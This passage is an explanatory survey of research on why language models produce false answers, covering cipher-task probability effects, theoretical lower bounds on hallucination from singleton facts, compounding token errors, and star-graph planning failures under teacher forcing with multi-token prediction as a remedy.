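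The experiment shows that probability affected accuracy on tasks where it should not have. The evidence that next-token prediction caused this is less direct, because all five models had that training and the study had no comparison model without it. McCoy and colleagues say that any system that models the distribution of text would probably show a similar sensitivity. They argue only that some versions of these tasks are harder for models than others, not that models are incapable of them.

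### How far the effect has shrunk

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, are a natural test because developers reward them for correct results. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated part of the study on OpenAI's o1-preview. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 92% for the most probable outputs to 47% for the least probable. It was about twice as accurate on probable sentences as on improbable ones, while GPT-4 had been about four times as accurate. But the gap in percentage points was 45 for o1-preview and 38 for GPT-4. The new model was therefore much better overall, but not clearly less sensitive to the probability of the answer.

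The difference between common and rare tasks shrank much more. o1-preview scored 100% on acronyms made from the first letters of words and 99.9% on the rare version, which uses the second letters. The tasks had become too easy to show all of the remaining difference. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was again substantially better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It decoded rot-12 about as well as rot-13 when the message was a probable sentence, but did worse on rot-12 when it was not. Even where accuracy was equal, o1-preview used far more tokens on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks.

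In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), with a shift of 12 and the best-performing prompt, GPT-4o got 36% of natural texts and 20% of random ones entirely right. *CipherBank* (2025) sorted models' decryption errors by type. In two of its breakdowns for rot-13, wrong names accounted for 58% and 38% of the errors. The large share of wrong names fits the Bayesian account, since the rest of a sentence gives little help in guessing a name.

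Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) report the largest improvement in *Strategy-Induct*. They tested 25 words at each of the 25 shifts. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o decoded 80% of the words, and the reasoning model o3-mini, at its high setting, decoded 98.4%, or all but ten of the 625. Single words are easier than the sentences GPT-4 had to decode, but a model with GPT-4's weakness on 22 of the shifts could hardly have scored so high. The test used only high-probability words, so it doesn't show how well the models decode improbable answers.

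By o3-mini, models did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones when the problems were easy. But o1-preview, the last of these models tested directly on improbable answers, still did much worse when the correct answer was improbable. That model is now two years old, and current ones are far more capable. A model that can write and run a short program can also avoid the problem entirely, because the program shifts each letter the same way regardless of the sentence.

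### Selecting the careful writers

The example with shares of 60%, 30% and 10% leaves out the prompt, which can contain evidence about who is writing. The main objection to blaming next-token prediction for false answers is that a prompt or a little further training can lead the model to imitate the careful writers in its training data. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Lin (2026) lists next-token prediction among the misconceptions that shape debates about these systems.

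The arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose the writers in the example belong to two equally large groups.

| Writers | Right | Wrong answer A | Wrong answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful half | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| Careless half | 25% | 56% | 19% |
| Everyone | 60% | 30% | 10% |

The same perfect predictor gives the right answer 95% of the time if the prompt makes it certain that a careful writer is answering, and 88% of the time if the prompt makes this only 90% certain. Only the prompt has changed, and it doesn't tell the model which answer is true. A prompt that indicates a careful writer can even make the model mostly right on a question that most writers get wrong, provided the careful ones are mostly right.

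Supervised fine-tuning can have the same effect without a special prompt, because its example answers come from people who were trying to answer well.

Selection removes many imitated falsehoods. OpenAI made GPT-3 much more truthful on TruthfulQA by fine-tuning it on both example answers and people's preferences. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reports that base models score substantially below chat models that do equally well on standard tests of ability. If post-training had mainly added knowledge, scores on the standard tests should have risen too. The comparison does not isolate selection, though, because post-training may also include rewards for correct answers.

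Prompts alone helped GPT-3 less. Lin and colleagues found that changing the prompt significantly changed how many of its answers were truthful, but not how many were both true and informative. With the best prompt, 37% of all its answers were true but uninformative. The prompt had mostly led GPT-3 to imitate writers who avoid false statements, which is useful but different from imitating writers who know the answer. Later models have learned more facts, so the same kind of prompt may help them more.

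Selecting for careful writers cannot remove errors that those writers share. Until the 1980s, medical textbooks commonly attributed stomach ulcers to stress and excess acid, but most are now known to be caused by a bacterium or by painkillers. A model trained only on text from before 1980 would have repeated the mistake most faithfully when asked for a leading physician's view. Selection also cannot supply answers to questions that no writer has yet answered. Rewarding correctness can help with those questions if a grader can recognise a right answer that nobody has written down.

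Prompting a model to imitate a careful writer also does little for errors in carrying out a procedure. A careful writer would decode rot-12 as reliably as rot-13, but a model imitating that writer still has to do the decoding. McCoy and colleagues gave models worked examples and, in a separate test, had GPT-4 reason step by step. Step-by-step prompts raised GPT-4's accuracy substantially, but with both kinds of prompt, accuracy still depended on how common the task was and how probable the output was. Chen and colleagues had models write general instructions for the cipher task and then follow them. This raised Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy from 44% to 61% but lowered GPT-4o mini's from 77% to 67%. The strongest models generally gained most on uncommon shifts. Where such prompts help, they probably give the model a better method rather than a better writer to imitate.

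Prompting a model to imitate careful writers can make wrong answers more likely when the model has not learned the relevant fact. Encyclopedias are usually right about birthdays and rarely contain the words "I don't know". A prompt that makes a model write like an encyclopedia therefore makes a definite date more probable, even if the model has not learned the correct one. This can happen even when the encyclopedias contain no errors.

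## Why error-free text still produces false answers

A model trained only on true sentences can still write false ones. It gives some probability to sentences it has never seen, and most of the plausible sentences about a stranger's birthday are false. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) used this observation to derive a lower limit on how often a model hallucinates. Kalai, Vempala and colleagues extended the result in their 2025 preprint and their 2026 paper in *Nature*.

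Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews were good. People post sentences like this, so a model that predicts text well should give them a fair amount of probability. But if the model makes one up, it is almost certainly false, because the model has no rule for working out what a particular person had for lunch. Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary. Systematic facts, such as 17 < 252,395, follow from a rule that a model can learn, and the limit does not apply to them.

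### Judging statements and writing them

Kalai and colleagues derive the limit by comparing writing true statements with recognising them. For example, an invented town has 100 residents, whom local texts mention equally often. Each text gives one resident's correct birthday in a fixed format, but the training data happens to include the birthdays of only 80 residents.

The plausible statements are "I don't know" and every pairing of one of the town's 100 residents with one of 365 dates. The set V contains the 101 valid statements, and the set E contains the 36,400 errors. The distribution p describes the town's texts, so it assigns a probability of 1/100 to each correct birthday and zero to each error. The model has its own distribution, p̂, and its hallucination rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ assigns to the statements in E.

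The "is-it-valid" problem is to tell true statements from errors. Half of the test examples come from p and are therefore true, and the other half are errors picked at random from E. A language model p̂ can be used as a classifier that labels a statement valid if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and labels it an error otherwise. The misclassification rate, err_iiv, is the share of test examples it labels wrongly.

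Suppose the model has memorised the 80 birthdays in its data and gives each one a probability of 1/100. It has the names of the other 20 residents but not their birthdays, so it spreads each one's 1/100 evenly over 365 dates. Each statement about them then gets a probability of 1/36,500, just below the threshold of 1/36,400. The classifier therefore labels all of these statements errors, including the 20 true ones. Those 20 make up 20% of the true half of the test, so err_iiv is 10%.

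### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 holds for every language model, as long as the training distribution contains no errors:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E|, the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, is only 0.3% in the town. If T is the set of statements above the threshold, then δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, the difference between how often the model writes statements from T and how often they occur in the source. In the town both figures are 80%, so δ is zero.

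The theorem therefore gives a lower bound of 20% − 0.3% = 19.7% on the hallucination rate. The model's actual rate is 19.9%, because it writes about one of the 20 unknown residents a fifth of the time and in those cases guesses the right date once in 365 tries.

The proof treats the statements above and below the threshold separately. Above the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are false statements that it labels "valid". Each adds 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv, because random picks from E make up half of the test. The model gives each of these statements a probability of more than 1/|E|, and all of that probability counts towards err. These mistakes therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

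Let B be the set of all statements below the threshold. The mistakes in B are true statements labeled "error". The source's texts contain only true statements, so these mistakes add p(B)/2 to err_iiv, and doubling that gives p(B). The model's total for B differs from p(B) by δ, because T and B together contain every statement. Very little of that total, at most |V|/|E|, can fall on true statements, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The remainder, at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|, falls on false statements. Adding the parts above and below the threshold gives the theorem.

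Some models never hallucinate, so a correct lower bound on the hallucination rate must allow for them. The lecture notes *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026) check three examples. A perfect model, with p̂ equal to p, makes an almost perfect classifier, and the term |V|/|E| accounts for any remaining mistakes. A model that picks valid statements at random classifies everything correctly, so the bound is zero or less. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes a poor classifier because it labels every other valid statement an error. But its δ is close to 1, since the source rarely contains that sentence, and this cancels the bound.

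### Why pretraining makes δ small

Theorem 1 allows δ to be large. Pretraining tends to make it small, and Kalai and colleagues explain why with a rescaling argument. Take a trained model, multiply the probability of every statement in T by 1 + α, then divide all the probabilities by a common factor so that they add up to 1 again. The lecture notes work out the new loss:

L(α) = L(0) + ln(1 + α p̂(T)) − p(T) ln(1 + α)

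The second term is the loss added by dividing by the common factor. The third is the reduction in loss on statements in T, which make up a share p(T) of the text. At α = 0 the slope of this curve is p̂(T) − p(T), whose absolute value is δ. If the slope is not zero, a small rescaling in one direction or the other lowers the loss. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment therefore has δ = 0 at a minimum of the loss.

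Suppose the town's model gave 90% of its probability to the 80 birthdays it knows and only 10% to statements about the other residents. It would hallucinate half as often, but its δ would be 0.1. Multiplying the probabilities in T by 4/9 and then rescaling would restore the 80–20 split and lower the loss by 0.044 nats per statement. Further pretraining would push the model towards this slightly lower loss, even though the change would double its hallucination rate.

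A δ of zero is only a weak form of calibration, since a model that gives every statement the same probability also achieves it.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave early evidence on calibration. Two plots showed that the pretrained model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test and that the model was less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala and the 2025 preprint both reprint the plots. The plots show that later training can reduce calibration, but they are indirect evidence for the theorem, because the model chose among four options instead of writing an answer. With three wrong answers for each right one, the ratio |V|/|E| is already a third.

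Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested the calibration of models' written answers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning (such as "Paris" and "It's Paris"), and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments on trivia, hard factual questions and mathematics, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including models with under a billion parameters.

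Many of the post-trained models were overconfident. In one family of models built on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version that also had preference training. This fits the rescaling argument, since supervised fine-tuning still minimises cross-entropy and preference training does not.

Nakkiran and colleagues also found a limit to the argument. To correct its confidence, a model must be able to estimate its answer before it writes the first word. It usually can't do this on mathematics problems that it solves step by step, and even base models were poorly calibrated on them. They were underconfident on school-level problems, where the most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples than its accuracy warranted. The argument should still hold for questions about birthdays, which need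 no step-by-step working.

### Facts that appear only once

Missing birthdays are easy to count in the town, but a developer can't count the facts missing from a real training set. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a method, devised by Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next example will contain one of these missing facts. If a developer removes one example at random, its fact will be missing from the remaining examples if and only if it appeared exactly once in the full set. The share of examples whose fact appears only once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next example will contain a new fact.

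Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate:

sr = (number of questions answered exactly once in the training data) / N

Here N is the total number of training examples, and examples that say "I don't know" do not count as answers. Because the singleton rate is a fraction of examples, not of people, the share of people who appear only once can be much larger. If 10 celebrities appear eight times each and 20 other people appear once each, the singleton rate is 20 out of 100 examples, or 20%, but two-thirds of the people are singletons.

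Singletons matter because a large number of facts seen once indicates that many others were never seen at all. The model need not get the singletons themselves wrong, and may have memorised every one.

Kalai and colleagues connect unseen facts to errors with a change of order. Training cannot depend on answers that are not in the data, so the trained model would be the same if someone chose those answers at random after training had finished. On these questions, any classifier built from the model does no better on average than a coin toss. It misclassifies half of them in expectation, and the factor of 2 in Theorem 1 turns that half back into the whole missing share. Replacing the missing share with its estimate gives Theorem 3, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

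err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E_c is the set of wrong answers to question c, and the formula uses the question with the fewest wrong answers. A birthday question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. The third term allows for chance variation in which facts entered the training data.

Kalai and colleagues use a 20% singleton rate for birthdays as an illustration, not a measurement. If δ is zero, the floor depends on the number of training examples as follows.

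| Training examples (N) | Allowance for chance | Floor on hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3% | none |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2% | 19.3% |

With 10,000 examples, the formula gives a negative lower bound, so it rules nothing out. The bound rises above zero only at about 330,000 examples. The proof is too loose to establish anything about smaller training sets, including that they are safe.

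With a large training set, a calibrated model can hallucinate at a rate close to the floor. Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm that memorises every answer it has seen and spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers to the other questions. With 100 million examples and the same singleton rate, it hallucinates at most 20.1% of the time.

Kalai and Vempala give two reasons to doubt that very large collections of text repeat every fact many times. Developers remove duplicate text, and in many kinds of data a roughly constant share of items appears exactly once however large the collection grows. For example, minutes of public meetings contain many details that nobody repeats, and an obituary may be the only page that gives a person's date of birth.

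### Changing the singleton rate

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) varied how often facts appeared in the training data and measured how often models hallucinated. They trained bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it, on sets of 10,000 entries from the film database IMDb. Each entry listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%.

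The slope is only half as steep as the singleton rate alone would suggest. The theory allows this if calibration also worsens, which it did. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the effect but not a one-to-one relationship. Miao and Kearns found that the strength of the effect varied considerably with the model and the data, and they treat the formula as a guide.

Deliberately making a language model less calibrated can reduce hallucination. When researchers gave extra weight to 312 of the 5,000 training examples in a bigram model, hallucination fell by half in some cases, because the model then favoured facts it had already seen over new combinations.

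Miao and Kearns repeated the work with four small transformers, fine-tuned on invented biographies. Again, the models hallucinated less when the singleton rate was lower. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40% in T5-small, at a singleton rate of about 28%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, though it would have kept improving slowly with ordinary training.

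The 40% figure probably doesn't carry over to current language models. Most of these share GPT-2's basic design, and in the two GPT-2 models the same late repetition increased hallucination. Repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8–10%. The study is also less independent than it might look, because the reviewers the journal lists, A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, are presumably Kalai and Vempala.

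### Is next-token prediction to blame?

The *Nature* paper attributes the pressure to hallucinate to next-word prediction, but Theorem 1 does not involve tokens. The loss on a document is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so a model that produced whole documents at once and minimised the same loss would have the same lower bound on errors. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that autocomplete is the problem, and point out that people also speak one word at a time. They attribute the errors to fitting a model to the distribution of text. This argument ignores the limits of computation, and writing one token at a time can cause further errors.

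Next-token prediction is enough to produce these errors because it is one way to fit the distribution, but other ways of fitting it can produce them too. The cause is the cross-entropy objective, which rewards a model for giving unseen statements as much probability as the source does, even when the model cannot tell which are true.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem. Theorem 3 already allows for any number of abstentions in the data. A calibrated model learns how often writers abstain on a kind of question, but those abstentions depend on what the writers knew, not on what the model has learned. If writers answer 90% of questions about birthdays, a calibrated model will also answer about 90% of the questions about birthdays it has not learned.

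The floor on the error rate disappears if δ is large, so a model can avoid this floor by giving up calibration. The town example shows that giving up calibration is necessary but not sufficient to prevent false answers.

| What the model does with the 20% of probability for unknown residents | δ | Floor | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads it over all their possible birthdays | 0 | 19.7% | 19.9% |
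| Writes only about the 80 known residents | 0.2 | none | 0% |
| Writes "I don't know" | 0.2 | none | 0% |
| Always gives 1 January (nobody's real birthday here) | 0.2 | none | 20% |

The last model is badly calibrated and still gives false answers. Das and Srivastava (2026) explain why in *Innovation*. They define innovation as the probability that a model assigns to statements outside its training data. Working within Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, they prove that a model that hallucinates must innovate, and that a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability. Poor calibration reduces hallucination only when it moves probability away from new statements.

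The theorems apply most directly to base models. Kalai and colleagues write that a well-aligned assistant should not hallucinate and should therefore be poorly calibrated in this sense. In November 2025 they asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for, and each gave a different false answer. All three had undergone post-training, so the lower bound for calibrated models cannot by itself explain why they guessed. The *Nature* paper attributes much of the guessing to tests that give no credit for abstaining.

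### The claim that hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no language model can avoid hallucination, whatever its training. They count any disagreement between a model and the ground truth as a hallucination, and use results from learning theory to show that no model can learn every computable function. The core of such proofs is a diagonal argument. Given a list of all possible models, one can define a truth that differs from the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second question, and so on, so every model on the list gets at least one question wrong.

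A language model that will always hallucinate on some of the infinitely many possible inputs can still do so very rarely. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves that a suitable algorithm with enough good data can make the probability of a hallucination as small as desired. The proof does not show that anyone could collect that much data. Theorem 3 suggests this would be hard for arbitrary facts, because the floor falls to zero only when almost everything in the source has been seen.

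Kalai and colleagues reply with an example of a program that does not hallucinate in the usual sense of producing plausible falsehoods. It uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, "I don't know" might still count as a hallucination because it differs from the true answer. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

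But the program's coverage would be very low. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) therefore examines how many inputs a system can be guaranteed to answer correctly without ever hallucinating.

### How realistic the assumptions are

Some of the simplifications make the floor too low, because real training text contains errors and most facts can be stated in many ways. Others could make it too high.

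Theorem 3 assumes that the answer to one question reveals nothing about the answer to another. Birthdays nearly satisfy this assumption, although one twin's birthday usually reveals the other's. Many other facts are partly predictable. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that if many people ate the same lunch every day, a model could learn those habits and hallucinate less, and their bound would then be too weak to be useful. Their theory also treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, whereas a model can use a person's country and decade of birth to rule out many false statements about that person's schooling.

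Das and Srivastava point out that the 2023 framework defines truth only by the source of the text, so a fact is any statement the source could produce. If the source is Wikipedia, a true sentence that Wikipedia would never contain counts as a hallucination. This hardly matters for birthdays in a fixed format, but it could exaggerate the amount of hallucination in open-ended writing.

The 2023 framework also leaves out prompts. The 2026 version includes them but assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as those in the training data. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors when it fails. Errors are likely to increase if users ask about more obscure people than web pages usually cover, but the error rate could be well below the singleton rate if users mostly ask about celebrities.

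### What singletons do not explain

Language models have often invented books, articles and court cases, and a US court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting cases that ChatGPT had made up. Singletons don't explain this well. Authors want people to find their work, so an article's title usually appears on a personal web page, in publication indexes and in other articles' references. The singleton rate for publications should therefore be low, and a low hallucination rate is possible under Theorem 3.

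Theorem 1 still applies, because a classifier can fail for reasons other than missing data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text. Kalai and Vempala had earlier suggested limited capacity as a cause, since the parameters that store titles must also store everything else the model has learned. If either explanation is right, letting the model look up references should help even when the database contains nothing beyond the training text.

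Kalai and colleagues illustrate this kind of failure with trigram models, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. In their example, the model must choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". Both beginnings end in "out of", so the model must give the same probabilities in both cases. Making "her mind" more likely improves its accuracy on the first and reduces it equally on the second, so its average error rate is always 50%. More training text would not help, even if every sentence in it were correct.

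Counting letters causes a similar problem for much newer models. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The right answer is 1, which anyone can work out from the letters alone. But the model receives the word as tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than as separate letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out one letter at a time and counted correctly. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the difference comes from how they process the word rather than from their training data.

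## Errors from learning and writing one token at a time

The lower limits on error in Kalai and colleagues' theorems would apply even to a model that produced whole documents at once. Working one token at a time could add errors in two ways. While writing, a model may make a small mistake and then have to continue from it. During training, it may never learn to look ahead, so that even its first token is a guess. The evidence for each of these claims is different, though critics often treat them as one.

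### Does every token put the answer at risk?

The computer scientist Yann LeCun made the best-known argument about writing in 2023. Let e be the probability that a token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. If every token carries the same independent risk, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.1%, the probability is about 37% at 1,000 tokens and 0.7% at 5,000. LeCun concluded from this that such models are "doomed" and recommended a different design, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

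The same formula also implies that a small gain in accuracy per step can make much longer tasks possible. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve it for the number of steps a model can complete with a given chance of success. For a 50% chance, an error rate of 1% per step allows about 69 steps, and a rate of 0.1% allows about 693.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether real errors are independent and impossible to recover from. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun also called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Counting mistakes also overstates e when a model corrects itself. If it writes a wrong number and fixes it two lines later, the answer never left the set of correct ones.

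Another objection is that most tokens carry hardly any risk. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. They give these k "key" tokens their own error rate:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

This split alone changes little. If 90 of 1,000 tokens are key tokens with an error rate of 0.5% and the rest are always right, the answer is correct 64% of the time. LeCun's formula gives the same result for the average error rate of 0.045%. The two formulas give different results only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. At 10,000 tokens, 900 key tokens would leave a 1% chance of a correct answer, while 200 would leave 37%. Arbuzov and colleagues expect this slower growth but have not measured it.

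### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors are independent with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt listed common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have given it an 86% chance.

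The researchers then replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history, but they also got worse when the history contained mistakes.

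Next-token prediction is a likely explanation. A page of wrong sums makes a model more likely to write another, just as a prompt can lead it to imitate careful writers.

LeCun's formula can be too optimistic. On repetitive tasks, *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' outputs were nearly always entirely correct up to a certain length. Beyond that length, accuracy fell to zero faster than it would if errors were independent, as the formula assumes.

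In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, written reasoning removed the effect of earlier errors. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. One possible reason is that training with rewards makes models less likely to continue whatever pattern they see. Another is that the program removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each new turn more independently.

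The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could add in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would have made about one error in 10,000 steps. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six numbers.

### Recovering from a mistake

Models can also reach the right answer after a mistake. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors into models' written reasoning on school-level mathematics problems. Models from DeepSeek's R1 family still gave the correct final answer in 55–78% of cases while leaving the error in place, and openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Recovery persisted on newly created problems, so memorised answers do not explain it.

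Another reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, often corrected the error openly. It recovered from 43% of the inserted errors on the school-level problems and 82% on a harder set. The R1 models' silent recoveries are good for someone who needs only the final answer, but they leave a false step in the working.

Self-correction is hard to teach by example. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that training on artificial mistakes and their corrections failed to teach models to correct their own mistakes, even on small multiplication problems and Sudoku. One likely reason is that the artificial mistakes differ from the ones models actually make.

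A program that checks each step and goes back when one fails can also limit compounding error if the model's individual predictions are good. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that training sometimes fails to make them good.

### Teacher forcing and the star graph

A model that predicts one token at a time can in principle write any text, because the probability of any text is a product of next-token probabilities. But predicting this way can affect what the model learns. During pretraining, the model predicts each token from the true text before it, even if its own earlier predictions were wrong. Researchers call this teacher forcing. When the model writes an answer, it continues from its own output instead.

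Bachmann and Nagarajan's task uses a star-shaped graph, with several arms of equal length leading from a central node. The model receives the central node, a goal node at the end of one arm, and a shuffled list of the graph's links. It must write the path from the centre to the goal.

Suppose one arm is 7→3→9→4 and the other is 7→5→1→8. If the goal is 8, the correct path is 7, 5, 1, 8. With teacher forcing, the model learns from these examples:

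| True path shown so far | Next node | How to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | Work out which arm ends at 8 |
| 7, 5 | 1 | Find the link that starts at 5 |
| 7, 5, 1 | 8 | Copy the goal from the prompt |

Only the first row requires planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the shortcut for the later nodes the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

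The first node is easy to find by working backwards, since 1 leads to 8 and 5 leads to 1. But a model that has not yet learned to do this must discover the whole chain of lookups at once. If it could choose among 10 operations at each of four steps, there would be 10,000 combinations, and perhaps only one would improve its prediction. The model could have learned the steps one by one by predicting the later nodes, but it already predicts those with the shortcut.

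The researchers trained models on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. GPT-Mini is a small transformer, and GPT-2 Large is a bigger one pretrained on ordinary text. Mamba has a different architecture. Each cell gives the percentage of correct paths for graphs with 2, 5 and 10 arms. Every path had five nodes, including the centre.

| Training method | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
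|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher forcing | 49.8, 19.1, 8.1 | 48.9, 19.4, 10.3 | 48.5, 20.2, 9.3 |
| Without the true prefix | 99.9, 0, 0 | 99.9, 99.0, 97.8 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Path written backwards | 99.7, 100, 99.8 | 99.9, 99.6, 99.8 | 98.5, 99.1, 99.5 |

With ordinary training, all three models did about as well as picking an arm at random, which would give 50%, 20% and 10% on graphs with two, five and ten arms. Compounding error could not explain this failure. Given a random first node, the models followed that arm to its end at least 95% of the time. Given the correct first node, GPT-Mini rarely made a mistake, even on paths of 40 nodes.

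To train without the true prefix, the researchers replaced the path in the model's input with a repeated placeholder. This removed the shortcut, and GPT-2 Large learned to predict the later nodes before the earlier ones. But it failed completely on graphs with 20 arms or paths of 20 nodes. The models without pretraining mostly could not learn even the training examples.

In another test, GPT-2 Large was trained to predict only the first node, with the rest of the path removed, and again did no better than chance. The first node is therefore hard to learn on its own, and the shortcut does harm by preventing the model from learning anything useful from the rest of the path.

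### Changing the task or the data

The failure depends on details of the task. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) reproduced it on graphs with only nine nodes, then found several ways to make small graphs learnable while keeping teacher forcing. These included hiding or replacing some nodes of the true path during training, varying the size of the graphs, and letting any node along the arm serve as the goal. If the goal is sometimes close to the centre, a model can learn one backward lookup first and then learn to chain several.

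Some of these changes left the shortcut available, so removing it is not necessary for learning the task. Frydenlund argues that the model needs easier versions of the same problem. None of the methods worked reliably as the graphs grew.

*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) changed only the training text, inserting a later node as a subgoal before the path. Models trained in the ordinary way could then solve some longer paths, including when they had to generate the subgoal themselves.

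A model can also succeed if it has memorised the graph. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues trained models on the links of one very large star graph and on some of its complete paths. The models could then find paths to other end nodes, although they had seen only the separate links of those paths. The models' internal representations placed nodes according to distance in the graph, which made the correct first step easy to identify without a long chain of lookups. The original failure, which involved graphs given in the prompt, may therefore not extend to facts learned in training.

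### Predicting several tokens at once

A more general remedy is to change the objective. In multi-token prediction, the model predicts the next k tokens at each position, using only the text up to that point. At position t, the loss is

L = −(1/k) [log p₁(xₜ₊₁) + log p₂(xₜ₊₂) + … + log pₖ(xₜ₊ₖ)]

With k = 1, this is ordinary next-token prediction. With k = 2, the model in the example above has to predict both 5 and 1 after seeing only 7, so it cannot find 1 by looking up the link from 5.

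*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares next-token and multi-token prediction on star graphs with two arms. A small transformer trained on 500,000 examples with multi-token prediction (k = 2) reached 100% accuracy, while one trained with next-token prediction stayed at 50% however many examples it had. Both models wrote their answers one token at a time, so the difference came from training.

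Multi-token prediction did more than remove the shortcut. The researchers also used graphs that branch at every step, where knowing the previous node does not reveal the next one. Next-token prediction now improved with more data, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings. Huang and colleagues proved that in a simplified two-layer transformer, the extra prediction trains the first layer to find the goal. The second layer can then find the node before the goal.

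The gain varies greatly by task. Predicting seven tokens instead of one raised accuracy from 10% to 87% on a logic problem called 3-SAT, but only from 60% to 65% on Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. On a block-stacking task in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025), predicting two tokens raised accuracy from 46% to 51% with the smallest training set and from 78% to 79% with the largest.

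Some evidence comes from larger models. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the two-billion-parameter model Gemma on four artificial tasks that required original answers. When trained without the true prefix, the model produced more original output and copied training examples less. It also learned these tasks through next-token prediction, but less efficiently.

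DeepSeek used a form of multi-token prediction to train DeepSeek-V3, the model that gave three wrong birthdays for Kalai. Predicting further ahead can help a model plan an answer, but it cannot supply a fact the model has not learned.

### Planning ahead in larger models

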